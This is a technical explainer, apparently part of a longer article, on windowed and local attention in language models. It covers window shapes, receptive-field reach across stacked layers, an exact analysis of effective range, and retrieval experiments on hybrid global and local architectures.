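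Agreement with human alignments tests whether attention is plausible to people, not whether it faithfully shows which inputs the model used. Ghader and Monz found that attention differed from human alignments almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, yet their model predicted verbs more accurately. A model may need the verb's subject or other nearby words to translate a verb well, so attention to words other than the aligned one can correctly reflect what the model used. In Luong and colleagues' results, the model variant with the best alignments also didn't produce the best translations.

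The plots are sharper partly because of how the weights are calculated. Suppose a source sentence has 50 words, all with equal scores. Global attention gives each word a weight of 0.02. A 21-word window gives each word inside it 0.048 and the other 29 words zero. With the bell curve, the weight is 0.048 at the centre, 0.029 five words away and 0.006 at the edge. The plot now has a peak even though the scores are all equal.

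The global plot also had pale stripes at "reality" and the full stop, the last two tokens of the English sentence. The model reads the source backwards, so it reads these tokens first, and the stripes may be an early example of an attention sink. A local attention window hides such stripes wherever it excludes those tokens.

The window probably excluded less than it seems to. Luong and colleagues trained on sentences of up to 50 words, but the source sentences in Ghader and Monz's similar corpus averaged 24.7 words, not many more than the 21 in a full window. Words outside the window could also influence $h_t$, the centre $p_t$ and the source states inside the window, because the recurrent network reads the whole source sentence and then carries its running state into the translation.

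### Windows in self-attention

In a transformer, the window usually surrounds the attending position. For a causal model with a window of $W$, *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) defines a mask that sets the score of the pair $(i,j)$ to minus infinity if $j>i$ or $j\le i-W$. Each position can then attend only to itself and the $W-1$ positions before it. Such windows are now common in large language models. Gemma 3, for example, uses a window of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers, according to an overview by Sebastian Raschka.

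A window removes most of the pairs of positions an investigator would otherwise have to consider. Full causal attention over $n$ positions permits $n(n+1)/2$ pairs, and a window of $W$ positions leaves $nW-W(W-1)/2$ of them. For 8,192 tokens and a window of 128, that is 1,040,448 out of 33,558,528, or about 3.1%. The reduction is uneven, since the first 128 positions keep all their inputs and the last keeps only 128 of its 8,192.

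Designers have tried several window shapes. The table shows which inputs position 18 can use under each one in a causal model, with small numbers for illustration.

| Scheme | Positions that position 18 can draw on |
|---|---|
| Sliding window of 4 | 15, 16, 17, 18 |
| Dilated window of 4, every second position | 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Separate chunks of 4 | 17, 18 |
| Current and previous chunk of 4 | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 |
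| Sliding window of 4 and one global token at the start | 1, 15, 16, 17, 18 |

Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, used both sliding and dilated windows to process long documents. A dilated window covers a longer stretch with the same amount of computation, but it skips positions, so a blank cell next to the attending position may only reflect the mask. They used dilation in only two heads per layer, and only in higher layers. In a small model that predicts text character by character, windows that grew from 32 in the lowest layer to 512 in the highest gave slightly better predictions than a constant width, and windows that shrank gave slightly worse ones.

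Chunked attention cuts the text into chunks and lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions in its chunk. Llama 4 does this in three out of four layers, with chunks of 8,192 tokens, according to Hugging Face's introduction to the model. In those layers, the last token of a chunk can attend to 8,192 tokens, including itself, but the next token can attend only to itself. This abrupt change can hurt predictions. *Gecko* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of an earlier chunked model, Megalodon, rose substantially near the boundaries. The paper's own model attends to the current and previous chunks, which avoids the sudden loss of context and suits graphics processors better than a window that moves one token at a time.

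Moving the window by whole chunks can also make it clearer which inputs a position had access to. The model in *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) attends to the tokens in recent chunks directly and to each older chunk only through a summary token. Because its window moves by whole chunks, no position attends to part of a chunk directly and to the rest through a summary.

### Letting training set the width

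The width of a window need not be a designer's guess. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, gave each head a learned span $z$. In the softmax, they multiplied the exponentiated score of a token at distance $x$ by

$$m_z(x)=\min\left[\max\left[\frac{R+z-x}{R},\,0\right],\,1\right]$$

and did the same in the denominator, so the weights still add up to one. With $z=100$ and $R=32$, a token up to 100 positions back counts in full, one 116 back counts half, and one 132 or more back doesn't count at all. Training also penalised long spans to save computation.

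In a 12-layer character model with a limit of 4,096, the heads in the lowest five layers kept the smallest possible span, 32 characters, while the spans of a few heads in higher layers grew to several thousand. These spans show which heads could have used distant characters in any text. They are weaker evidence of which characters a head did use. If a head has a short span, attending further back may have helped, but not enough to outweigh the penalty. A head with a long span may still put nearly all its weight on recent characters in a given text.

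Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a span that depends on the current input, citing Luong and colleagues' work as a precedent. The span lengthened at the start of words and in the middle of compounds, such as before the "l" in "overlook", probably because the last few letters there don't help much in predicting the next one. The model predicted text no better with this span than with fixed ones, but the span's length roughly indicates where the model needed more context.

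### Adding a few global tokens

A window alone can exclude inputs the model needs. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) compared simple masks on texts of 512 tokens, short enough for full attention to be practical. The columns give scores for predicting hidden words, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

| Permitted positions | Hidden words | SQuAD | MNLI |
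|---|---|---|---|
| All (BERT) | 64.2 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Window | 58.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Random positions | 60.1 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| Window and random positions | 62.7 | 85.1 | 80.5 |

Random positions did better than neighbouring ones on all three tasks, which is evidence against the idea that a model mostly needs nearby inputs. BigBird therefore adds a few global tokens that attend to every position and that every position can attend to. *BioBigBird* (2026) applies the same combination to biomedical text.

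Longformer also has global tokens, chosen to suit the task. For classification, the global token is the special token used to predict the class. For question answering, all the question's tokens are global. On WikiHop, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, removing global attention lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 65.5% in otherwise identical models.

Global tokens make the mask less informative. After one layer, the state at a global token can contain information from the whole text, and in the next layer every position can draw on that state. A large weight on it could therefore reflect information from any input. Zaheer and colleagues prove that one global token is enough, in principle, for a model to approximate any continuous function from input sequences to output sequences over a bounded range of inputs. That token can therefore, in principle, make up for everything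 the window excludes.

### What one local layer guarantees

Zaheer and colleagues write the output of an attention layer in a form that shows exactly what a mask excludes. If $N(i)$ is the set of positions that position $i$ may draw on, then

$$\text{Attn}(X)_i=x_i+\sum_{h}\text{softmax}\left(Q_h(x_i)\,K_h(X_{N(i)})^{\top}\right)V_h(X_{N(i)})$$

where $x_i$ is the state at position $i$ on entering the layer, $X_{N(i)}$ holds the permitted states, and the sum runs over the heads. No other state appears on the right-hand side. If an investigator changes a state outside the window and keeps $x_i$ and the permitted states fixed, the output at $i$ stays exactly the same, whatever the model has learned. The same is true after the feed-forward step. A tiny weight under global attention offers no such certainty.

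Even with this guarantee, a window of 128 leaves 128 candidates for the input that the layer used, and choosing among them from the attention weights raises all the problems it does in global attention.

The guarantee also does not cover the contents of the permitted states. Excluding a position also excludes its word only in the first layer, because later states inside the window may already carry information from outside it. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) narrows the window in higher layers to save computation, on the grounds that lower layers have already passed the content of early tokens forward. A model with a narrow window near the top can therefore still rely heavily on distant inputs.

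Even so, a window can stop a whole model from using a distant fact. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) hid a five-digit key in repetitive filler text and prompted Mistral 7B v0.1 for it at the end. Every layer of this model has a window of 4,096 tokens. The model returned the key in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. When the key was just beyond the window, the model usually output a sequence such as "1234567890".

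Kannekanti and colleagues then switched the window off without changing the model's weights. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the model found the key at every distance they tried, so the mask had caused the failures. But at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model without a window produced gibberish, even when the key was close to the question. Removing a mask therefore isolates its effect only at lengths the model can handle without it. The task also requires an exact string, and a model might carry the general topic of a passage past the window's boundary but lose its digits.

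## Stacked windows: how far inputs can and do reach

Stacking layers lets inputs from outside a window reach a state indirectly, as "Anna" reached "keys" in the second layer of the earlier example. Each additional layer extends this reach by a fixed number of positions.

### The exact reach

Write $R_\ell$ for the greatest distance, in positions, from which an input can affect a state after $\ell$ layers. Before the first layer, each state depends only on its own token, so $R_0=0$. A window of $W$ positions includes the current one, so the oldest position in it is $W-1$ steps back. The state there may already depend on inputs $R_\ell$ steps further back, which gives

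$$R_{\ell+1}=R_\ell+(W-1),\qquad R_L=L(W-1)$$

*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) derives the formula this way. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. A single windowed layer that runs $T$ times reaches $T(W-1)$ positions back, just as $T$ separate layers would. Many papers give the reach as $LW$, which is only $L$ positions more, because they count the positions in each window instead of the steps between them.

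Mistral 7B has 32 layers, each with a window of 4,096 tokens, so information can travel up to 131,040 positions through the stack. In the hidden-key test, however, the model never returned a key that was more than one window back.

The formula also assumes that every layer has a window and that nothing else mixes positions. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose first layer has global attention, so the input to every windowed layer already contains information from the whole preceding text. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports a less obvious exception in models that label each item of a sequence. The normalisation step in these models pools over the whole sequence, so they have access to more of it than the formula predicts.

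How far content can travel depends on the mask's shape as well as its size. Deng and colleagues discuss PowerAttention, a pattern in which a position can also draw on the positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps back. With the ten offsets from 1 to 512, content can travel 1,000 positions in six layers, because 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. A sliding window with ten earlier positions would need 100 layers.

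### What a purely local model can recognise

If every layer is local, two texts with the same last $L(W-1)+1$ tokens produce the same prediction, unless a position encoding reveals how long each text is. Adding layers increases this number of tokens, but it is fixed for any given model. Li and Cotterell (2026) work out exactly what such a model can compute in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*.

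They treat a transformer as a recogniser, which reads a string of tokens and accepts or rejects it. A language here is a set of strings. It is definite if, for some number $m$, the last $m$ tokens always determine whether a string belongs to it. The strings that end in "ab" form a definite language, with $m=2$. The strings that start with "a" do not, because the first token can be any distance from the end.

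Li and Cotterell translate attention into temporal logic, which has operators for statements about earlier positions. The operator Y means "at the previous position", and P means "at some earlier position". A head that can attend only to the previous token can compute Y, and a global head can compute P. For models with limited numerical precision and no position encoding, the match is exact.

| Heads | Operators | A language they can recognise | One they cannot |
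|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token only | Y | Strings ending in "a" | Strings starting with "a" |
| Global | P | Strings starting with "a" | Strings ending in "a" |
| Both kinds | P and Y | Strings containing "a" directly followed by "b" | Brackets nested two deep |

Local attention makes a global model more expressive, even though a global head can already attend to every token in the window. Without position information, a global head can detect that an "a" occurred somewhere earlier but cannot pick out the last token.

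For the same reason, a window of one is the most powerful size in this theory. Li and Cotterell's mask excludes the current token, so their window of one covers only the token before it and corresponds to $W=2$ in the formula above. A head with a window of four can detect an "a" among the last four tokens but not its position. Models with only such heads recognise some, but not all, of the definite languages. However, it may take up to four layers with a window of one to do what one layer with a window of four does. A sufficiently informative position encoding would remove the advantage of a window of one.

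To test the theory, Li and Cotterell trained small models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Without position encodings, the models behaved as predicted. Models with a window of one were perfect on both definite languages tested, and global models were perfect on both languages that need only P. Models with a window of one and an even split of local and global heads were perfect on all six languages that the theory predicts they can handle. Models with windows of two and four failed even on the definite languages. Adding either of two common position encodings to the global models did not make up for their lack of local heads.

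Li and Cotterell also trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Mixing global heads with local heads that had a window of one gave the lowest perplexity under all three position encodings they tried, between 11.5 and 69.7 points below global attention alone. They present this as a sanity check, because larger models and longer training could change the results. When all the heads were local, wider windows did better under two of the three encodings.

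With a window of one, attention weights don't show how much a model relied on the previous token. A softmax over one position always gives that position a weight of 1, whether the token was essential or irrelevant. The mask already identifies the only candidate, so the weight adds no information.

### Xiao's argument for a short range

The reach includes every input with at least one route to a state, however little that input influences the state. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "effective receptive field" for the region of an image network's input whose influence, measured by gradients, is not negligible. They proved that in simple cases this influence follows a bell curve, which covers a shrinking fraction of the reach as layers are added. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, however,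 apply the term to the full $LW$.

Guangxuan Xiao, who also led the work on streaming with attention sinks, applied the idea to language models in a 2025 post. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises the conclusion that the effective range is proportional to $W$ rather than $LW$, "regardless of depth". The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) sets out the steps.

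The argument assumes that each position attends evenly to the $W$ positions in its window, and that the residual connection contributes a fixed share $\alpha$ of every new state:

$$h_t^{(\ell)}=\alpha\,h_t^{(\ell-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1W\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}h_{t-j}^{(\ell-1)}$$

Typical values of $\alpha$ are said to lie between 0.9 and 0.99. Content from $d$ positions back needs at least about $d/W$ attention steps to arrive, and each step passes on only the share $1-\alpha$. The influence $P_L(d)$ of a token at that distance should therefore satisfy

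$$P_L(d)\le C\,(1-\alpha)^{d/W}$$

for some constant $C$. If the effective range ends where the exponential factor falls to 1%, then

$$d=W\,\frac{\ln 100}{\ln\left(1/(1-\alpha)\right)}$$

This comes to 2.0 windows for $\alpha=0.9$ and 1.5 windows for $\alpha=0.95$. The formula does not include the number of layers. The cut-off is a choice. *Stacking SWA Notes*, another summary of the post, suggests 0.1%, which would give 3.0 and 2.3 windows.

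Later papers repeat the conclusion with varying strength. Deng and colleagues restate the bound and conclude that the range stays at about 1.5 windows no matter how many times a layer runs. This is hard to reconcile with the main part of their paper, which presents looping as a way to turn computation into context. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, cite Xiao only for "sublinear growth" with depth. This claim is weaker because the range still grows with depth, though slowly.

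### Solving the model exactly

Xiao's model is simple enough to solve without a bound. Follow the influence backward from the final state, one layer at a time. In each layer, a share $\alpha$ stays at the same position, and the rest moves back by a distance spread evenly from 0 to $W-1$. This is a random walk. The number of layers in which the walk takes an attention step follows a binomial distribution with $L$ trials and probability $1-\alpha$, and each such step covers $(W-1)/2$ positions on average. The mean distance of the influence is therefore

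$$\frac{L(1-\alpha)(W-1)}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to depth. For a large window, the standard deviation is close to

$$W\sqrt{L\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{3}-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4}\right)}$$

The table gives the results for $\alpha=0.9$ and a window of 1,000 tokens, assuming that the walk does not reach the start of the text.

| Layers | Mean distance, in windows | Standard deviation, in windows | Influence from more than two windows back |
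|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 24 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 48 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 96 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 96% |

With 48 layers, most of the influence comes from tokens beyond the supposed limit of two windows. A single token two windows back has nearly ten times the influence of the token immediately before the current one. Few paths connect that nearer token to the final state, because most paths take several attention steps back and go past it.

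It is a mistake to treat $C$ as independent of the number of layers. Two attention steps in two particular layers shrink the content to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But a 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs of layers in which those steps could happen, as well as routes with more than two steps. Altogether, 96% of the influence passes through at least two attention steps.

The inequality can still hold for a given depth if $C$ is large enough. With $\alpha=0.9$, every 20 additional layers move the mean one window further back, where the exponential factor is ten times smaller, so $C$ has to grow at least tenfold. A range calculated with a fixed $C$ therefore leaves out the effect of depth that it is meant to measure. Deng and colleagues call the bound tight for distances far below the full reach, but two windows out of 48 is such a distance.

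Part of Xiao's warning still holds. The mean distance is always $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the reach, so it is only 5% of the reach when $\alpha=0.9$. With $\alpha=0.99$, the mean in a 48-layer model is only about a quarter of a window. A range of a window or two may therefore be about right for many models, but the figure depends on both the residual share and the number of layers. It would be better to calculate it from the attention shares that Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated for each layer than from one assumed value of $\alpha$.

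### Spread is not distance

Without a residual connection, a second formula in the argument gives an effective range of about $0.58\,W\sqrt L$, so a model with four times as many layers would reach only twice as far. This range is twice the standard deviation of the random walk, which is $0.29\,W\sqrt L$.

The standard deviation is a sensible measure of range in Luo and colleagues' image networks because the filters extend equally in both directions, which centres the influence on the output's own position. In their experiments, the measured size grew roughly with the square root of depth, as predicted.

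A causal window extends only backward, so the centre of influence also moves back with each layer. Without a residual connection, it lies $L(W-1)/2$ positions back. For 48 layers and a window of 1,000, the range formula gives about 4,000 tokens. But the influence centres almost 24,000 tokens back, with about 95% of it within 4,000 tokens on either side of that point. The most recent 4,000 tokens have almost no influence. Deng and colleagues include the moving centre in their bell curve but report only the curve's width as the range.

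No working language model behaves like this, because all of them have residual connections. But the result fits Wu and colleagues' theorem that stacked windows without residual connections gradually shift influence toward the start of the text.

### What even weights leave out

The exact solution corrects the model's arithmetic, but the model is still unrealistic because it assumes that heads attend evenly, which trained heads do not. If all heads in the 48-layer example put their full weight on the oldest position in the window, the mean distance would double to 4.8 windows. If they all put it on the previous token instead, the mean distance would be 4.8 tokens, even with the same mask, depth and residual share.

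Attention weights also depend on content, which an average over evenly weighted tokens doesn't capture. A head can pass on one important token almost undiluted while giving hundreds of others almost no weight. The average also doesn't capture how a small share of a state can determine an answer if later layers respond strongly to it.

Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, measured how windowed layers favour nearby positions in practice. They trained models of 120 million and 350 million parameters that alternate between windowed and global layers, with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between the states at two positions, which is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

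Before training, the weights are roughly even, and the output at each position is an average over its window. With a window of 64, neighbouring positions share 63 of the 64 terms in their averages, and positions 64 or more apart share none. The similarity of the outputs at distance $d$ should then be about

$$c(d)=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac dW\right)$$

In the untrained models, the similarity fell with distance inside the window and leveled off beyond it, whatever the length of the text. In a global layer, by contrast, the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 average almost the same tokens, so being ten positions apart makes little difference.

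Training strengthened this preference for nearby positions. Smaller windows made it steeper and also lowered prediction loss, which is consistent with Li and Cotterell's finding that narrow windows complement global attention well. The preference persisted when Dawes and colleagues removed the position encoding inside the windows, so that encoding was not its only cause.

Two states can be similar without either influencing the other, so these measurements do not give an effective range. They still suggest some caution in interpreting precise peaks in an attention plot. If neighbouring states contain much of the same information, a head that attends to one may be using content it could also have taken from another.

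### Information that outlasts the window

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models can still use content from outside the window. They gave five models a text containing a secret code, followed by neutral filler and a question about the code. At each step, the models kept the keys and values of only the latest 512 tokens. DeLise and Cromelin did not retrain the models for this limit, and they applied it to the global layers as well as any windowed ones.

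The stored keys and values came from states that the model had computed while earlier tokens were still available, so they could contain information from discarded text. As a control, DeLise and Cromelin gave the same models only the last 512 tokens, and the models computed all the states from those tokens alone. The final position has access to the same tokens in both conditions, but in the control their states cannot contain information from the discarded text.

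The models scored four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy with the rolling store after it had discarded the code itself. The last column comes from a harder version, in which an early instruction says that the code will follow a certain marker, and at least 512 tokens of filler separate the instruction from the code.

| Model | Code just discarded | Code 10 tokens before the last 512, longer introduction | Code discarded, instruction far earlier |
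|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% | Near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% | 40% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 63% |

Of the models compared, only Mistral 7B and Meta's Muse Glimmer were originally designed with sliding windows. Training with windows may have led them to pass information forward, but the comparison cannot establish this because the models also differ in size, data and numerical precision.

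Mistral probably succeeded here, after failing the hidden-key test, because it only had to rank one correct token above three others instead of reproducing an exact string. It can do this with very little information about the code. DeLise and Cromelin stress that they measured information useful for one task, and that the discarded text may not be recoverable. A wrong answer also does not prove that the information was lost, since a state may contain information that the model cannot use for that question.

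The experiment also tests Xiao's range only at its edge, because the code was never more than 768 tokens, or one and a half windows, from the end. In the hardest trials, the instruction was roughly two to three and a half windows from the end. Muse Glimmer's 63% suggests that it still used the instruction, though a code may stand out from neutral filler even without an instruction.

Even in the easy trials, the model used context from outside the window. A plot of Mistral's attention weights at the final step would cover 512 tokens and omit the discarded code, because no head could attend to it. The model still chose the right code 97% of the time.

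The labels inside the window can also mislead. In one set of trials, the code was still the oldest of the last 512 tokens, but the phrase introducing it as the secret code fell outside them. Average accuracy was 96% with the rolling store and 40% when the models computed the states afresh. The code was available in both conditions, but its state reflected the introductory phrase only with the rolling store.

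The comparison is a practical check for any model with a window. If the answer changes when the model recomputes its states from the visible tokens alone, earlier text was contributing to it. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that earlier text did not contribute, because the model may have used that text originally and still be able to reach the same answer without it.

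## Hybrid models: which layers fetch distant information

Mistral 7B, which uses local attention in every layer, couldn't repeat a key more than one window back. Hybrid models avoid this by keeping global attention in some layers and using a method that needs less compute in the rest. A distant input can then affect a prediction directly through a global layer or step by step through the others.

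### How current models mix their layers

The layers that use less compute have either a sliding window or recurrence. A recurrent layer compresses all the input so far into a fixed-size memory, so it has no attention weights for individual positions to plot. Papers often call recurrent layers of this kind "linear attention" and ordinary attention "softmax attention".

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of five local layers to one global layer, or four to one in the smallest model. Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* adds that the last layer is always global. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a model for maths and web search, describes two local layers after the last global one. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes three local layers before each global one, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has three recurrent layers per global layer. The table's counts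 for gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 come from *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026), and those for OLMo 3 and Granite come from *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Global layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 of 60 | Window of 1,024 tokens |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 7 of 35 | Window of 512 tokens |
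| gpt-oss-120b | 18 of 36 | Window of 128 tokens |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13 of 52 | Window of 2,048 tokens |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 of 32 | Window of 128 tokens |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1 in 4 | Sliding window |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16 of 64 | Recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 1 in 4 | Recurrent (Kimi Delta Attention) |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 4 of 40 | Recurrent (Mamba-2) |

*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Kimi K3 as a recurrent hybrid, and Inkling and MiMo-V2 as sliding-window hybrids. DeepSeek-V4, another recent model, compresses its inputs instead.

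The simplest of the recurrent layers, Lightning Attention, shows what the memory does. With $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ the query, key and value at position $t$, the memory $S_t$ and the output $O_t$ are

$$S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad O_t=S_tq_t$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old content fade. If the vectors have length 64, the memory holds 4,096 numbers per head, however long the text is. An attention head with vectors of that length stores 128 numbers per token, or about 2 million for a text of 16,384 tokens. Mamba-2 lets the rate of fading depend on the current token. Gated DeltaNet also removes what the memory already holds under a key before it writes a new value there.

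The recurrence expands to $O_t=\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{t-s}(k_s\cdot q_t)\,v_s$, so an investigator can reconstruct a coefficient for each earlier position. But these coefficients can be negative and needn't add up to one. Bandarkar and colleagues consider comparisons between them and ordinary attention weights unreliable.

In a hybrid model, the attention masks rule out earlier inputs only in the first few layers. In ZGCM-1, the reach is 635 positions after the first five layers and covers all the preceding text from the sixth layer on. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which layers fetch distant content.

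### Limiting one kind of layer at a time

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six hybrids with a baseline that had only global attention, all trained under matched conditions. Each hybrid alternated global layers one for one with layers of another kind. In three hybrids, the other layers used attention windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and in the remaining three they used Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The main comparison covered four model sizes, from 71 million to 217 million parameters, trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

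All seven designs reached almost the same loss on ordinary text. They differed more on LongPPL, a version of perplexity meant to track how well a model uses long texts. Early in training, the hybrid with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst, but with enough training the designs ended up close together. At a larger size, 665 million parameters, this convergence is mostly a forecast from fitted curves, because Qiao and colleagues trained only the baseline and the 128-token hybrid at that size.

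One test of which layers carried long-range information used the 217-million-parameter hybrids with the most training and limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Limiting the global layers sharply worsened LongPPL in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers barely changed it.

The second result was certain in advance for the sliding-window hybrids, because none of their windows was longer than 2,048 tokens. It is informative only for the recurrent hybrids, whose memories could have carried content from the whole text but evidently carried little that mattered for this measure. The sharp effect of limiting the global layers is harder to interpret, because part of the damage could come from losing an attention sink if the limit also cut those layers off from the first token.

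In a second experiment, Qiao and colleagues did not alter the models' computation. They hid a piece of information in a long text and asked about it at the end. After each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the hidden item from the state at the last token of the question. In the hybrids, the classifier's accuracy rose almost only at global layers in the middle of the network, and some of the other layers lowered it. In the baseline, accuracy rose steadily across the middle layers. A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, but these results agree with the first experiment about which layers bring in distant information.

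Larger models show the same pattern. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) started from a small Llama model, kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and converted the other 492 into recurrent heads. Removing heads individually then showed that 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent ones.

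Michalak and Abreu show that retrieval fails without attention. This is weaker than their conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, since retrieval may also fail without other parts of the model.

### Why a wide window can delay retrieval

The slow start of the 2,048-token hybrid has to do with retrieval heads, the heads that fetch specific content from far back in the input. Qiao and colleagues identified the two strongest retrieval heads in each trained model and traced them back through earlier saved versions. One of their measures was the normalised entropy of a head's attention weights while the model looked for the hidden item:

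$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\ln\alpha_j$$

The normalized entropy of a head's attention is 1 if the head spreads its weight evenly over all $n$ permitted positions and 0 if it puts all its weight on one. A head that divides its weight equally among four of 16,000 tokens scores 0.14. In the 2,048-token hybrid, the entropy stayed high for much longer than in the others, and the heads' query and key matrices took longer to settle. Low entropy alone would not prove retrieval, because a head that puts all its weight on an attention sink also scores 0.

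Qiao and colleagues call the delay "Large-Window Laziness". If a wide window already contains most of what helps predict the next token, training does little to teach the global layers to use tokens outside it. Gradients from an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model fit this account. Tokens between 512 and 2,048 positions back still had substantial influence, but beyond that the influence fell to a flat baseline.

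This evidence is indirect, but *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) had already tested a similar idea by changing the training. Its models had 1.4 billion parameters and alternated sliding-window layers with recurrent ones, with no global attention. Averaged over text lengths, a model with a 128-token window found hidden items 16 percentage points more often than one with a 2,048-token window, although the wider window gave slightly better perplexity. On one test with texts of 131,000 tokens, the short-window model was still about 30% accurate, while the other was close to zero.

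Cabannes and colleagues then trained a model whose window switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens for each batch, except in the last tenth of training. Tested with the wide window, it still found hidden items about as well as the short-window model. The wide window therefore hurt retrieval through its effect on training, not through its use at test time. They also saw wider windows hurt retrieval in models that mixed local and global layers.

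Short windows thus make a model rely on whichever other layers can carry long-range information. In these models, those were the recurrent layers, so the finding that recurrent memories carry little long-range information applies to hybrids that also have global layers.

If global layers fetch most of the distant information, improving them should improve retrieval. Qiao and colleagues removed the position encoding from the global layers of their 128-token hybrid and left it in the local ones. At 665 million parameters, the score for finding hidden items in texts of 16,000 tokens rose from 65.9 to 82.3, while the average on 19 short-text tests hardly changed. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes the same arrangement in a much larger model.

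Qiao and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their largest model has fewer than a billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They left out some widely used recurrent designs, including Kimi Linear. They trained on long texts from the start, whereas developers usually train on short texts first and move to longer ones later.

The order of training seems to matter. Liu and colleagues followed the usual order, training first on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. Before the second stage, hybrids with short windows did better on texts longer than those in training. During the second stage, however, hybrids learned to use long texts better if their windows were widened, so a short window is not always best for retrieval.

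### Testing the layers one by one

*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that long-range recall depends disproportionately on a subset of the global layers. In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a subset in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 36 global layers. An automated research system designed and ran the study.

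The test began with a 2,048-token window in every layer while the model read the prompt, plus access to the first ten tokens. It then switched one layer at a time back to global attention and measured how much the loss on the correct answer fell:

$$\Delta_\ell=\mathcal L(\text{windows in all layers})-\mathcal L(\text{global attention in layer }\ell\text{ only})$$

Each score was an average over 64 prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Layer 15 had the highest score, 0.011, which corresponds to a rise of about 1% in the probability of a typical answer token. The nine highest-scoring layers were unevenly spaced, at 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34. Tang and colleagues kept global attention in these nine and compared the result with other choices of layers on 500 questions about long conversations.

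| Layers with global attention while reading the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0% |
| Every second layer (18) | 65.0% |
| The nine with the highest scores | 64.6% |
| Every fourth layer (9) | 54.2% |
| Nine chosen by their attention patterns | 38.2% |

Choosing layers by their attention patterns worked much worse than spacing them evenly. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the attention-based method, which normally keeps the first 100 tokens available, because here it kept only ten. Still, the result suggests that attention weights alone are not a reliable guide to which layers need distant input.

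In all five conditions, every layer returned to global attention when the model wrote its answer. The scores therefore show where distant context helps while the model reads the prompt, but not which layers fetch the answer at the end. Switching on one layer at a time also undervalues layers that are useful only in combination.

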